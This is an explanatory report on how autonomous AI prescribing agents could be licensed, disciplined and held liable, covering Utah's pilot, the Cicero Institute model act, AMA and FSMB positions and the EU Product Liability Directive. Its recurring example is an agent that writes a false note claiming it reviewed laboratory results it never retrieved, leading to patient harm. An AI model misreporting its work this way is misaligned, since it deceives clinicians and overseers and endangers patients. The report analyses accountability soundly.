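An auditor can report that an agent wrote a false note but usually can't stop it from writing another. A licence would give somebody that power, as it gives state medical boards power over physicians. No comparable system covers autonomous prescribers. Slides from the State of Utah list the gaps, including the lack of any regulatory category for software that behaves like a semi-autonomous practitioner. Utah has temporarily waived its licensing rules for one company, Doctronic, to let it renew prescriptions. Proposals for a permanent system differ on who or what should hold the licence.

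### The parts of a medical licence

In November 2025, Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar and two colleagues argued in JAMA Internal Medicine for licensing generative AI much as states license clinicians. They compare today's worries about AI with late nineteenth-century worries about quack remedies and unevenly trained doctors. The table is a shortened version of their comparison as set out by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Bressman is a senior fellow.

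| Part of the licence | Human clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Entry examination | Accredited degree and national board examinations | Technical tests of defined skills |
| Supervised training | Period of clinical training | Supervised pilot in an accredited "implementation centre" |
| Scope | Approved services, patients and degree of independence | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy |
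| Local permission | Hospital grants privileges for particular procedures | Hospital's AI committee chooses which licensed functions to allow |
| Renewal | Continuing education and periodic assessment | Annual rerun of updated tests, plus reports on performance |
| Discipline | Fine, retraining, suspension or revocation | Probation, required patches, suspension or revocation |

The examination would be the easiest part of licensing for an AI agent to pass, but a pass would reveal less about the agent than about a medical graduate. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, and the lisinopril agent failed because it never retrieved the facts it needed. Most current models would probably answer correctly if asked whether a potassium of 5.9 mmol/L is a reason to hold off renewing the drug. A better examination would put the agent in a simulated clinic, leave the high result in the laboratory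 system, and check whether the agent requests it. Examiners could test an agent on a thousand simulated patients overnight, but they would have to keep the cases secret so that vendors couldn't tune their agents to pass.

Supervised training raises a different problem. After a residency, a physician takes the same habits to the next hospital. Every copy of a model is likewise identical to the one piloted, but its surroundings differ. An agent might do well at an implementation centre with a reliable laboratory connection, then renew lisinopril without seeing the patient's results at a clinic where the connection fails. The old Epic sepsis model's scores varied widely between four health systems for broadly similar reasons. Bressman and colleagues deal with this through local permission, which works if the hospital has an AI committee with the staff to test the agent, but a three-doctor practice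 is unlikely to have one.

A physician's licence is very broad. It doesn't stop a psychiatrist from treating a broken wrist, and the limits come mostly from hospitals, insurers and the psychiatrist's own good sense. Nobody should rely on an agent's good sense in the same way, so its licence would need a much narrower scope. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, suggest how to write one. They define five levels of autonomy:

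- **A0:** the system provides information.
- **A1:** it gives advice.
- **A2:** it prepares an order that a human must approve in each case.
- **A3:** it acts within set bounds without approval for each case.
- **A4:** it manages care over time and adapts as it goes.

A level applies to one task and action in one workflow, so a single agent can have several. The lisinopril agent might have A3 for renewals when the chart contains a normal potassium result from the past year, and A2 when it doesn't. Liu and Liu would also withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that justified it fail. If the laboratory connection went down, for example, the agent would need a clinician's approval until the connection worked again. Liu and Liu don't claim to have shown that this is safe, and they want independent researchers to test whether different people would assign the same levels.

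The comparison with physicians is weakest on renewal. A physician changes slowly, so a check every year or two is reasonable. A vendor can change an agent's prompt in an afternoon, and the new prompt may discourage refusals when the old one didn't. If a vendor updates its agent every month and the board reruns its tests once a year, 11 of the 12 versions go into use untested. The licence should therefore name a version of the whole agent, including its prompt and tools, and the vendor should have to repeat the tests before releasing each significant change. The computing would cost very little, but someone would also have to write the test cases and examine the failures.

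Discipline may work better on software than on people. When a board sends a physician for retraining, it changes the behaviour of one person, and the lesson may not last. If the board orders a vendor to make the potassium query compulsory, every copy of the software can have the new rule by the next day. Bressman and colleagues also want a public database of disciplined models and the plans to correct them, so that a hospital in another state could find out about the fault.

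The drawback is that copies of an agent share the same faults, as do products built on the same model. Suppose two companies build prescription-renewal agents on one developer's model, and a board revokes one company's licence because its agent ignores abnormal laboratory results. The other company's agent probably has the same defect but is still licensed. The board would have to find out whether the fault lay in the model, the prompt or the laboratory connection before it knew whose permission to withdraw.

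### Clearance by the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already treats some medical software as medical devices and reviews it before sale. Many devices reach the market through clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already sold. An autonomous prescriber has no obvious predecessor, so it might need a more demanding review.

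Bressman and colleagues think this system works best for a product from one manufacturer that does one narrow job, such as classifying suspicious spots on lung scans. A generative system can do many jobs, and one company may build the underlying model, another adapt it, and a third supply its tools, with no clear rule about which of them answers to the regulator. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises their view that the general-purpose language models already used in medicine probably meet the legal definition of a device but remain largely unregulated. The FDA has signalled a hands-off approach to the Utah pilot, which fits that description. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, has since called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI (AMA).

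Clearance and licensing also serve different purposes. The FDA considers whether a product is safe and effective for a stated use, and can act against it if it proves dangerous. It doesn't regulate the practice of medicine and isn't set up to decide whether a particular patient's renewal met the standard of care. A medical board does investigate individual cases. For the patient harmed by the lisinopril renewal, a body that can take a complaint, demand the log and question the people responsible would be more useful than a certificate that the product performed well in testing.

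The two systems could work together. Bressman and colleagues would still have the FDA assess an AI system before it enters use, partly so that developers don't have to apply to 50 states. Ideally, a new federal digital licensing board would oversee everything. State medical boards could handle continuing oversight and discipline, with a federal body to harmonise their standards. This is sensible, but the boards would need a lot of help. Their members know how to judge a colleague's treatment of a patient, but few could tell whether a vendor had changed a model since the complaint.

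### The Cicero Institute's model act

The most detailed proposal comes from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Version 2.0 of its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill that state legislators can adapt, would create a new type of healthcare provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The provider would be a company or other legal entity, so the software itself would not hold the licence.

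A company operating the lisinopril agent would need a licence with the highest autonomy modifier, L3, because no human reviews each case. The licence would let the agent prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances. The company would have to carry malpractice insurance, post a bond of at least $50,000, appoint a medical director and report adverse events. It would owe patients the care that a reasonable and prudent human provider would give. The director of the state's licensing division could subpoena documents and testimony, so an investigator could question the engineer who wrote the prompt. The director could also suspend or revoke the licence.

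The other provisions mostly favour the applicant. The regulator has 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the project needs full ethical review. If it misses that deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional licence once an official swears, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, bonding, safety, reporting and compliance. This licence lasts 90 days or until the regulator decides, whichever comes first. An agent that handled 100,000 renewals a year could send about 25,000 in 90 days.

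The sworn statement resembles the attestations that physicians sign, and the official who makes it can be prosecuted for lying. But it concerns the company's readiness to operate, and nobody swears to anything about a patient.

An ordinary first licence is provisional for at least two years. During that period the regulator can limit the number of patients, the area or the conditions treated, and can require physicians to confirm a set number of decisions first, as Utah does. These restrictions have exceptions. A company can ask for early conversion to a full licence if it clearly meets the benchmarks, and a state would normally have to recognise another state's unrestricted licence for similar services unless the other state's rules were materially less protective. Limits on area and patient numbers also don't apply to patients who consent and have a physician's referral or attestation that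 they meet one of several criteria, such as having multiple chronic conditions. Many people who take lisinopril also have diabetes, so they could qualify, though a requirement for physician review would still apply to them.

Making a general rule would be the hardest part for a regulator. A nine-member advisory board appointed by the governor must approve any rule that materially restricts what licensed companies may do. Approval takes two thirds of the voting members, or six, so four can block a restriction. Four seats go to licensed clinicians, one to a member of the public, and four to people with expertise in fields such as health technology, ethics or patient safety. The regulator must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

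Requiring every agent to retrieve a recent potassium result before renewing lisinopril would probably count as a material restriction and so need six votes. The regulator could impose the same condition on one provisional licensee without a vote, but companies with full licences could carry on as before until the board acted, even after a patient had been harmed.

The Cicero Institute defends this two-thirds rule as protection against professional turf wars. The concern is reasonable, since physicians have a financial interest in who else may prescribe. But the remedy is one-sided, because relaxing a rule needs no supermajority. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?*, a commentary by Azra Bihorac (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), points out that the two-thirds rule, the mandates on insurers and a cap on some damages serve the economic interests of AI companies.

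The Act also bars other licensing boards from restricting anyone's lawful use of a licensed AI service or disciplining them for it. According to the Cicero Institute's own summary for legislators, the medical board would verify safety data before a company gained full access, but version 2.0 gives that decision to the head of the licensing division.

Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the proposal in 2026, and neither bill passed. The Iowa bill would likewise have licensed a "corporate or legal entity". ALEC, a network of mostly conservative state legislators, has since posted a nearly identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its members to debate. The Cicero Institute published version 2.1 of the proposal on 25 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, it still includes the automatic licence, the two-thirds vote and the protection for medical directors.

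The Act's approach to the FDA depends on calling the agent a service. Its Class A licence is for AI services that don't rely on FDA clearance, and a separate Class B is for products that have it. The Cicero Institute describes the Act as designed to work with the FDA, but its *Unleashing Clinical AI*, written for a more commercial audience, promises start-ups deployment "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances". An agent that meets the federal definition of a device remains a device even if a state calls it a service. The Act states that it doesn't authorise anything federal law expressly prohibits.

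### Clinical Logic Snapshots

Version 2.0 of the Act requires a licensed company to keep an unalterable "Clinical Logic Snapshot" of every version of its AI system that it puts into use. The company must store each snapshot for two years so that the state can "replay" the logic used for a particular patient and audit that decision. The snapshot includes the prompt, the decision logic and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

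A licence is a good place for this duty, but the clause exempts any component the company can't access, and it gives third-party general-purpose language models as an example. Many vendors build agents on such models, which they rent over the internet. Their snapshots would contain the prompt and the surrounding rules, but not the model that produced the decision to renew the lisinopril.

The investigator could still read the prompt and, if it discouraged unnecessary refusals, ask the company why. But once the developer had retired the model, the investigator couldn't run counterfactual tests to find out whether the agent would have heeded the potassium result.

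The exemption also creates a bad incentive, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has to preserve everything, while a competitor that rents a closed model has less to store and explain. A better clause would restrict licensed companies to models whose developers promise to keep each version available for testing. Developers wouldn't have to hand over their weights, because they could run the state's test cases themselves under supervision. Small vendors might struggle to get that promise from a large developer, although a state-wide requirement would give them some bargaining power.

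Replay also requires a record of the information the agent received. The snapshot clause covers versions of the software but doesn't require a log of each patient's case. The regulator could require one under its power to make rules about record-keeping. Without a log, an investigator might have an exact copy of the agent but be unable to tell whether it ever received the laboratory results.

Two years is also too short. The Act requires companies to carry liability insurance that continues after they close, for the state's malpractice time limit plus one year. In a state with Utah's outer limit of four years, the insurance would last five years, but the company could delete the snapshot after two. A patient could then bring a valid, insured claim after the company had lawfully deleted the best evidence. The clause also doesn't specify when the two years begin. If they start when a version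 goes into use, a company could delete the snapshot of a version that is still writing prescriptions.

### Authorising a function

The AMA rejects the idea that AI could hold a medical licence, answering the title question of *Who can be licensed as a physician?* with "Not AI". But it accepts that some systems will take on clinical work. In October 2026 it published a framework for AI agents, based on the principle that "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework poses four questions about the tasks an agent may perform, the situations in which it may perform them, and who is accountable.

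In the framework, "licensure" means permission for a system to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine", according to a footnote quoted by Nonalgorithmic. Bihorac writes that the AMA would license a function, whereas the Cicero Institute's bill would license a provider.

A licensed provider has a general status, with patients, duties and a right to bill, and the Act presumes that its services are allowed unless somebody identifies a specific risk. Under a functional authorisation, by contrast, an agent may do only what somebody has approved. The lisinopril agent, for example, might be permitted only to renew blood pressure drugs for patients with recent normal results. Before it could renew drugs for heart failure, its operator would have to justify the change.

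Functional authorisation doesn't identify who is accountable when a task goes wrong, so the framework has to settle that separately. If a supervising physician is always accountable, the problem of a clinician approving one renewal a minute returns. The AMA represents the profession that would lose work to autonomous agents, which explains some of its caution but doesn't make its argument wrong.

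Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group with no such stake, goes further. It wants every prescription, including renewals, to remain attributable to a licensed clinician, and has asked the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) to press for this. It objects that licensed clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the state boards that license and discipline physicians. In May, it set up a workgroup to write recommendations or model guidelines on AI for those boards, partly in response to the spread of pilots like Utah's (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The recommendations followed in December. *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reports that they call for tighter oversight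 and accountability for AI tools that deliver medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, and for standards like those that apply to doctors.

The federation can't impose any of this, because its recommendations take effect only where state boards adopt them. In a state that had passed the Cicero Institute's bill, the medical board could adopt the federation's standards in full and still have no authority to apply them to a licensed AI company.

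### The threat of revocation

A licence is supposed to protect patients even when nobody is investigating, because its holder is afraid of losing it. A physician who loses a licence can no longer practise a profession that took a decade of training to enter, and other states will usually find out. This fear can influence decisions as they are made. A tired physician may open the laboratory results partly because missing an abnormal result could lead to a case before the board.

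A model has no career to protect, so the threat of losing a licence has to work through the people who design and run the agent. These people make most of their choices long before a patient asks for a refill. The threat suits the original lisinopril case quite well, because a compulsory laboratory query is a design choice, and a company that feared for its licence might have included one. It suits the variant less well, because if the agent retrieved the result and renewed the drug anyway in one case out of thousands, nobody at the company made a choice about that patient.

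Money complicates the comparison. Suppose that the compulsory query would cost the company $200,000 a year, mostly for clinicians to handle the renewals it blocks, and that the licence is worth $20 million. A company that considered only profit would add the query if

$$p \times L > C$$

where p is the extra yearly chance of losing the licence without the query, L is the value of the licence and C is the yearly cost of the query. Here p would have to exceed 1 per cent. If the regulator rarely sees a log and p is 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is $100,000 and leaving the query out is cheaper. If regular audits raise p to 2 per cent, the expected loss is $400,000 and the query pays for itself. These numbers are invented, and most companies have other reasons not to harm patients. They do show that a severe penalty deters little if the regulator is unlikely to discover the fault.

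Physicians face similar odds but can't spread the risk. An investor with shares in 30 companies can accept the failure of one, and the people who ran it can start another. Version 2.0 of the Cicero Institute's bill requires criminal background checks on anyone who owns 10 per cent or more of an applicant. But losing an AI licence isn't a crime, and nothing in the bill expressly stops the same owners from applying again under a new name. A regulator could easily close this gap by asking applicants about previous revocations and refusing any that had moved the same agent to a new company.

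A company's size can make revocation a stronger threat but also harder to carry out. Revocation would end all the company's business in the state at once, and the bill would make that business more valuable by preventing insurers from refusing to cover a service solely because a licensed AI provider delivered it. A company with a single product might therefore fear revocation as much as any physician does. But an agent that sends 100,000 renewals a year, each for 90 days, has about 25,000 patients. If the state revoked the licence, all of them would need another prescriber within three months. The bill requires a continuity plan and the transfer of patients' data within 72 hours, but transferring the data would not renew their prescriptions. A regulator might well hesitate to revoke the licence, and a company that expected this would be less deterred.

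A regulator's threat to impose a penalty is more believable when the penalty is small. Suspending only the permission to renew prescriptions for drugs that raise potassium would inconvenience far fewer people than a full suspension, and the regulator could do it the day after finding the false note. This is a practical argument for the AMA's approach, or for the levels that Liu and Liu propose, even in a state that prefers to license companies. There is no direct evidence for any of this because the bills that would have tested it in Idaho and Iowa failed.

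States already license organisations such as hospitals and pharmacies, so there is precedent for licensing a company. But a pharmacy generally has to name a pharmacist in charge, who can lose their own licence if the pharmacy breaks the rules. The Cicero Institute's bill also requires a named physician, the medical director, but makes that person less accountable. Holding the post doesn't by itself count as practising medicine on the agent's patients or automatically make the director professionally liable for what the agent does.

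Blaming the medical director for each of 100,000 renewals they never saw would be unfair, but they did approve the protocol and could have asked whether it required a potassium result. A state could require the medical director to sign each version of the protocol and to risk their own licence if they approved one that no careful physician would have accepted.

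## Who is liable when an agent harms a patient?

Revoking a licence can stop an agent from renewing more prescriptions, but it doesn't help a patient who has already been harmed. Suppose that five weeks after the lisinopril renewal, the patient collapses and arrives at hospital with a potassium of 7.1 mmol/L. Doctors restart the patient's heart, but the lack of oxygen has caused permanent brain damage. The family could seek compensation from the physician, the clinic or the company that built the agent, and each claim requires different proof.

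### Four routes to compensation

*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) reviews how existing law applies to medical AI. A patient can sue a clinician for negligence, hold a hospital or clinic responsible for its staff and its choice of tools, or sue a developer over a defective product. Under strict enterprise liability, which is mostly still a proposal, the organisation behind the agent would pay for any harm it causes, whether or not anyone was careless, and would have to carry insurance for this.

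| Route | What the patient must prove | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the clinician | The clinician owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the professional standard and so caused the injury | Chart, laboratory results, access log |
| Responsibility of the hospital or clinic | An employee was negligent at work, or the organisation was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the agent | Employment contract, renewal protocol, prompt, test results, earlier complaints |
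| Product liability of the developer | The agent had a defect, and the defect caused the injury | Action log, design documents, counterfactual tests, reports of similar failures |
| Strict liability of the enterprise | The agent's action caused the injury | Action log, pharmacy record, hospital records |

Whichever route the family takes, they need to prove that the renewal caused the collapse, and this could be the hardest part of the case. In an ordinary American civil suit, they would have to show that it more likely than not did. Their medical expert would argue that a careful prescriber would have repeated the test and stopped the lisinopril, and that the potassium would then have fallen within five weeks. The defence might reply that the patient's kidneys had failed suddenly, so stopping the drug would have made little difference.

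If the patient had collapsed the morning after the renewal, the claim would probably fail. The line in the chart would still be false, but it wouldn't have caused the injury, because one day without the drug would hardly have helped.

### If a physician signed the renewal

If a physician approved the agent's draft, negligence is the most straightforward claim. According to Iong, most legal experts treat AI that assists a clinician as a tool and hold the clinician responsible for the final decision. The family would need an expert to testify that a careful physician checks potassium before renewing lisinopril, and an access log to show that this physician didn't. They wouldn't need to know why the agent wrote "recent labs reviewed".

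The physician could argue that a careful colleague would have trusted the note too. Experiments suggest that many would have, but common practice is only evidence of what a careful physician should do. The standard of care may also change as the tools improve. Iong describes an emerging argument that physicians could be negligent for not using a highly accurate AI tool when it would have prevented an error. A physician who disagreed with such a tool would then risk a lawsuit whether or not they followed it, and might defer to it against their own judgement.

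If the physician is an employee, the clinic is also liable for the physician's negligence, however carefully it hired and trained them. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If the physician is an independent contractor, as many American physicians are, the family might have to prove that the clinic itself was careless. Their best evidence would be the conditions of the review, such as a screen that didn't show laboratory results and a queue of 60 renewals an hour.

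The family could also argue that the agent was defective. In many states they would have to identify a safer design that was practical at the time, and an obvious one is to require the agent to query the laboratory. But the developer has a good defence, because it can argue that the physician who signed made the decision. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Developers therefore have a financial reason to keep requiring a physician's approval, even if the physician can't realistically check anything.

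American law is also unsettled on whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design, and let those claims proceed. This was an early ruling by one trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

### If nobody signed it

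If no physician approved the agent's action, the claim against an individual is very weak. The clinician of record never saw the case, and a court might find that the medical director owed no duty to a patient they had never treated.

Vicarious liability doesn't obviously apply either, because it requires a negligent employee, and software isn't legally an employee. Iong describes two possible solutions. A court could treat the agent as if it were the clinic's employee or instrument, or it could hold that the duty to provide safe care is non-delegable, meaning that the clinic keeps the duty whoever or whatever does the work. A claim that the clinic itself was negligent depends less on new law, and the family could base it on the clinic's own protocol, which let the agent renew lisinopril without a potassium result.

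The developer sold the agent to act without a physician, so it can no longer easily blame one. It could still blame the clinic's laboratory connection or the company behind the underlying model, and each party has only part of the evidence. Iong adds that a "defect" is hard to define when a system keeps learning after its sale, because the system may behave in ways its developer never designed. This would be an unconvincing defence if the agent's log showed that its version and prompt were fixed.

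The family has a harder case in the variant where the agent retrieved the potassium result of 5.9 and renewed the prescription anyway. Suppose the clinic had tested the agent on 1,000 simulated patients with high potassium and the agent had refused every renewal. A jury could reasonably conclude that nobody had been careless, and the negligence claims would fail. A product claim might still succeed, because a fixed rule blocking renewals above 5.5 mmol/L would have been a safer design. The family could make that argument without explaining what happened inside the model.

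But some errors have no such simple remedy. If an agent overlooks a hint of kidney trouble in a patient's message, the family may be unable to identify a careless person or a better design. Strict liability might then be the only way for them to get any compensation.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

The AMA published a framework on liability for clinical AI on 29 October 2026. *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as building on the AMA's recent guidance on clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside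 their control.

A court applying that argument to the signed lisinopril renewal would look at what each party had the authority to decide, what it knew and what it could have prevented. The physician couldn't see the potassium result on the screen the clinic had designed. The vendor could have found out in testing that the agent sometimes claimed to have done a review without making a query, and could have prevented this with one rule. Most of the responsibility would therefore fall on the clinic and the vendor, much as Sarangi and Datta would divide it.

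In November, according to Bettelheim, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. An organisation that required physicians to use a particular product would be responsible for any harmful errors that resulted. In one of the AMA's examples, which closely resembles the lisinopril case, an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs.

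The physician's protection depends a lot on the words "as intended". A vendor could write in its instructions that physicians must check every laboratory result before approving a renewal. Any physician who relied on the agent's note would then have misused the product and lost the protection. But if the law ignored such instructions, physicians would have less reason to open the results even when they easily could. It might be fairer to ask whether the physician could have seen the result in the time the clinic allowed.

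The AMA's members would benefit from this protection, but physicians haven't always asked for so much. At an AMA panel described in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, one speaker said physicians who use AI should understand that "they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The same speaker wanted developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring the systems' performance.

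### Contracts, insurance and damages caps

Contracts can change who pays, whatever a court decides about fault. Under an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses from lawsuits. If a jury ordered the vendor to pay the lisinopril patient $2 million and the clinic had signed a broad indemnification clause, the clinic could have to pay the whole amount. The vendor would then have little financial reason to fix the flaw. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's framework targets these clauses.

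A company can also try to limit its own liability to patients, as Doctronic did in its terms of service in Utah. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce such limits in medical care, but a patient who reads them may give up on a claim before asking a lawyer.

Nolan (2026) reports in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* that Doctronic also has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. The company says this ensures that the AI is held to the same legal standards as a doctor. An insurance policy can't do that by itself, because courts and legislatures set the standard of care. The policy only provides money if the company falls short of that standard. How much it would help an injured patient depends on its maximum payout and exclusions, and Nolan gives neither.

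In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Malpractice insurance is separate, but a policy written for the services of licensed professionals may not cover a prescription that no professional approved. A clinic should agree with its insurer in writing on whether such prescriptions are covered before it turns on an autonomous agent.

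The Cicero Institute's model act caps the non-economic damages, such as those for pain and disability, that patients can recover from companies with provisional licences. It also gives those companies a liability safe harbour if they are in substantial compliance. The institute argues that the cap encourages companies to enter the market while keeping them accountable for negligence. Several states already cap these damages for human clinicians.

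Such a cap affects some patients much more than others. Suppose it limited non-economic damages to $250,000. A retired patient with $100,000 in medical bills and $900,000 in non-economic losses would recover $350,000 instead of $1 million. A 40-year-old with the same injury could also claim decades of lost wages, which the cap doesn't limit. American lawyers usually take injury cases for a share of the award, often about a third, and a third of $350,000 may not cover the cost of experts who can examine an AI system, so the retired patient might not find a lawyer. The cap also applies when the least is known about how well an agent works.

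### The case for enterprise liability

Iong proposes that a clearly identified person or organisation should be responsible for every use of AI in health care. When AI assists a physician, the physician would still be responsible. As systems become more autonomous, more responsibility would move to the enterprises behind them, backed by insurance and continued oversight after the product goes on sale.

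One argument for holding the enterprise liable is that it can do far more than a patient or a physician to make an agent safe, because it can test the agent, read the logs and change the software. Hospitals that pay for an agent's failures also have a reason to vet it carefully. Patients get a defendant with the money to compensate them, though insurance would need to be compulsory because a start-up with one product might go bankrupt after a single brain injury claim.

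Some legal scholars have suggested giving autonomous AI systems legal personality, so that patients could sue the system itself. Iong rejects this. No jurisdiction has adopted it, and any fine would come from the system's owners or from a fund that others had paid into. Legal personality could also let the people who built or used the system avoid responsibility.

Strict liability is harder to define in medicine than for a burst dam. Lisinopril sometimes causes dangerous swelling of the face and throat even when the prescriber has done everything right, so an enterprise that had to pay for every injury following a renewal would be paying for the drug's risks as well as the agent's faults. Sweden offers a possible compromise. Its care providers must carry patient insurance, which generally pays for injuries that better care could have avoided, without requiring the patient to prove negligence.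 In the lisinopril case, an assessor applying that test would ask whether a careful prescriber would have renewed the drug, and would disregard the agent's reasons.

Developers and hospitals have reasonable objections. Iong concedes that placing all liability on hospitals could discourage them from adopting useful AI or make monitoring too expensive. A developer can object that it doesn't control the clinic's prompt or laboratory connection. Bettelheim reports a related complaint about regulation from AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, which wants the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

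Holding agents to a stricter liability rule than physicians also creates a fairness problem. Suppose physicians seriously injure ten patients in every 100,000 renewals but compensate only the two who can prove negligence. If an agent injured five patients in the same number of renewals and its insurer had to pay all five, the agent would injure half as many patients and still cost more to insure. Clinics might then keep using physicians even though the agent is safer. A legislature could avoid this by applying the same rule to physicians and agents, but that would mean rewriting malpractice law for everyone.

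Insurers face a different problem, because one faulty update can injure patients at hundreds of clinics in the same week. Physicians' mistakes are mostly unrelated, so an insurer can predict roughly how many claims 10,000 physicians will produce in a year. It can't make that prediction for 10,000 copies of one agent, and it has few past claims to learn from. If cover is too expensive or nobody will sell it, requiring insurance effectively bans the agent. That may be right for an agent with a bad record, but it would also keep out a good agent just because it is new.

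### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has made it considerably easier to bring claims against software companies. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*), makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products regardless of fault. According to Inside Privacy, it extends to AI and other software and allows compensation for psychological harm. It covers software used over the internet as well as installed software.

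The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the Directive helps with the evidence. Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. In the lisinopril case, the false note and the laboratory result should be enough to make the claim plausible. The family could then ask for the action log, the prompt and the vendor's test results.

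Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product is defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence. A vendor therefore can't improve its position by withholding a damaging log. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal. The short retention period in the EU's AI Act weakens this protection, because the family might not get the presumption if the vendor lawfully deleted the log after six months.

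Article 10 also helps patients when the evidence is available but too complex to interpret. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient can show that they are likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes these presumptions as rebuttable, so the company can still present evidence against them.

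This would be most useful in the variant where the agent saw the potassium of 5.9 and renewed the drug anyway. The family couldn't explain why it did so, but reruns might show that the agent nearly always renewed lisinopril at that level. That would be good evidence of a likely defect, and the company would then have to disprove the defect. If the agent almost always refused in the reruns, the presumption would be much harder to get.

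A manufacturer can also avoid liability under the Directive if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may remove this defence. The defence wouldn't cover a missing laboratory query, since a simple test would have revealed it. The Directive doesn't cover a clinic's negligence in using an agent, which remains a matter for national law. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove how an AI system caused harm, but the European Commission withdrew it.

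Contract terms matter less under these rules than in the United States. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person under the Directive, so a limit like the one in Doctronic's terms of service wouldn't affect such a claim.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December, a date corrected from the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third of member states had published draft bills as the deadline approached, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* also reported uneven progress.

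The delay matters to patients because a directive generally gives them no direct claim against a private company until their country has passed a law implementing it. After the deadline, courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't create a right to disclosure that the law clearly excludes. Two patients harmed by the same agent in neighbouring countries could therefore have very different chances of winning compensation.

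### Access to logs in American courts

American patients have no equivalent presumption, but they have broad rights to demand documents once a lawsuit begins. The family could request the action log, the prompt and the vendor's internal emails. Such a request can produce millions of pages, as in the Cigna case. Reviewing that many pages is practical in a class action with thousands of patients, but one family could hardly afford it.

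US rules on lost evidence are less favourable to patients than the EU's. In federal court, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic records it should have preserved for a lawsuit because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them. The judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side, but can tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. A clinic that carelessly let its log expire after the family complained would probably avoid that presumption. Most malpractice suits are in state courts, whose rules vary.

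Patients have had some success with claims that don't depend on how an algorithm works. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2025), patients alleged that UnitedHealth had used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off payment for their post-hospital care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those based on the insurance contract to proceed, because the insurer's documents said clinical staff or physicians would make the decisions.

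The same reasoning could help the lisinopril patient if the clinic had promised that a physician would review every renewal. The family would need only the promise and a log showing that no physician had opened the case. Bettelheim quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, as saying that courts around the country are holding companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. The Alabama case shows that a well-written licence can still protect a developer.

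### Deterrence without an explanation

Liability can influence a company even if nobody can say why its agent acted, because the company only needs to expect that injuries will cost it money. Suppose an agent causes ten serious, avoidable injuries a year, each worth $500,000 in damages, and that an additional safety check costing $1 million a year would prevent all of them. A company interested only in profit would add the check if

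$$c \times w \times \$5{,}000{,}000 > \$1{,}000{,}000$$

where c is the share of injured patients who make a claim and w is the share of those who win.

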